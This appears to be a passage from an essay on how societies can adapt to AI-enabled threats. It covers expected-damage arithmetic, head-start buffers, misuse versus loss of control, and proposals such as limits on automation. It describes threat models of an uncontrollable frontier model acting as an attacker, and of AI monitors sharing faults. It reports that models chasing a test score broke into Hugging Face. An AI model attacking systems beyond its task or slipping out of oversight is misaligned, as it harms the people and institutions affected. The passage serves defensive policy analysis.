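If a is the number of attempts in a year, s the share that succeed and d the average damage, expected damage is a × s × d. Halving each factor cuts the total to an eighth, so several mediocre measures can together make a good defence. Nuclear weapons are harder to defend against because d is so large and the measures in the second and third rows of the table have so little effect, so defence depends almost entirely on avoidance. Remedy can help much more with a power cut, since a hospital with its own generator can keep working even if the attack succeeds.

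Bernardi and colleagues see adaptation as a complement to controls on AI. Like Toner, they expect controls on a fixed capability to become too intrusive as costs fall, and they think even controls on only the leading systems would need adaptation alongside them. They also want governments to encourage companies to use their lead over widely available systems for defence. Anthropic did something close to this with Mythos.

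### When the buffer is too short

The condition r ≤ w + L can fail even if everyone agrees on what to do. Updating a browser takes days, but power and water companies often keep control equipment for decades. A four-month head start was useful to Mozilla, but it would be almost useless to a utility that had to replace its equipment. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after doctors understood the harm. There is far less time to respond to AI.

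A buffer can also disappear without warning. Toner worries that some techniques could suddenly make existing models much better at hacking, just as using more computation on each answer improved Qwen3-4B. If people had already downloaded such a model, L would be zero, and any warning would have to come from w.

Several threats arriving at once would strain the same institutions. If a government needs twelve months to prepare for each new capability and another arrives every six months, it will be a year behind after two years and two years behind after four. Toner is pessimistic about society's chances if several kinds of misuse, economic disruption and a loss of control over AI all arrive within a few years.

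Societies usually improve their defences after an attack, as banks do after a fraud. This works if the first attacks are small. If a pathogen killed millions in its first release, societies would learn from it only after unacceptable harm, so defences against the worst attacks have to be ready before there is any direct evidence that they are necessary.

### Misuse and loss of control

Toner doesn't apply her argument to loss of control, because humanity has long experience of adapting to the misuse of new tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than people.

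The lag L protects people only if the leading developer is not the source of the danger. A frontier model that its developer can't control would be dangerous on the day the frontier reached T, leaving defenders only the forecasting time w. They would also lose their usual advantage of having a better model than the attacker, because the frontier model would itself be the attacker.

Many defences are also designed around human attackers. Threats of prison or retaliation deter people who fear them, but nobody knows whether they would deter an AI system. A bank's security staff look for outsiders breaking in, but an AI agent that does the bank's work may already have passwords and permission to change its software. If companies use AI to monitor other AI, both systems could have the same faults. In the break-in at Hugging Face, the models were trying to do well on a test, and no person had decided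 to attack the company.

Bernardi and colleagues also describe a slower way of losing control of AI that involves no attack. Institutions might hand over one decision after another because AI seemed to decide better, until people could no longer supervise the results. They suggest adaptations such as limits on automation in high-stakes work, human approval of some decisions, protection for whistleblowers, and ways to remove AI systems from powerful positions. Patching would not prevent this loss of control, because the institutions would have given the systems their power voluntarily.

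Some of the same defences would still help. Repairing a software flaw keeps both AI and human intruders from exploiting it, and a DNA supplier can refuse a suspicious order whether a person or an AI placed it. These measures could limit what an uncontrolled system does, unless it found another route. They can't be the main safeguard, because people designed them against attackers at most about as capable as themselves. Preventing a leading developer from building or deploying an uncontrollable system is a frontier target, and at first it concerns only the few companies able to build one.
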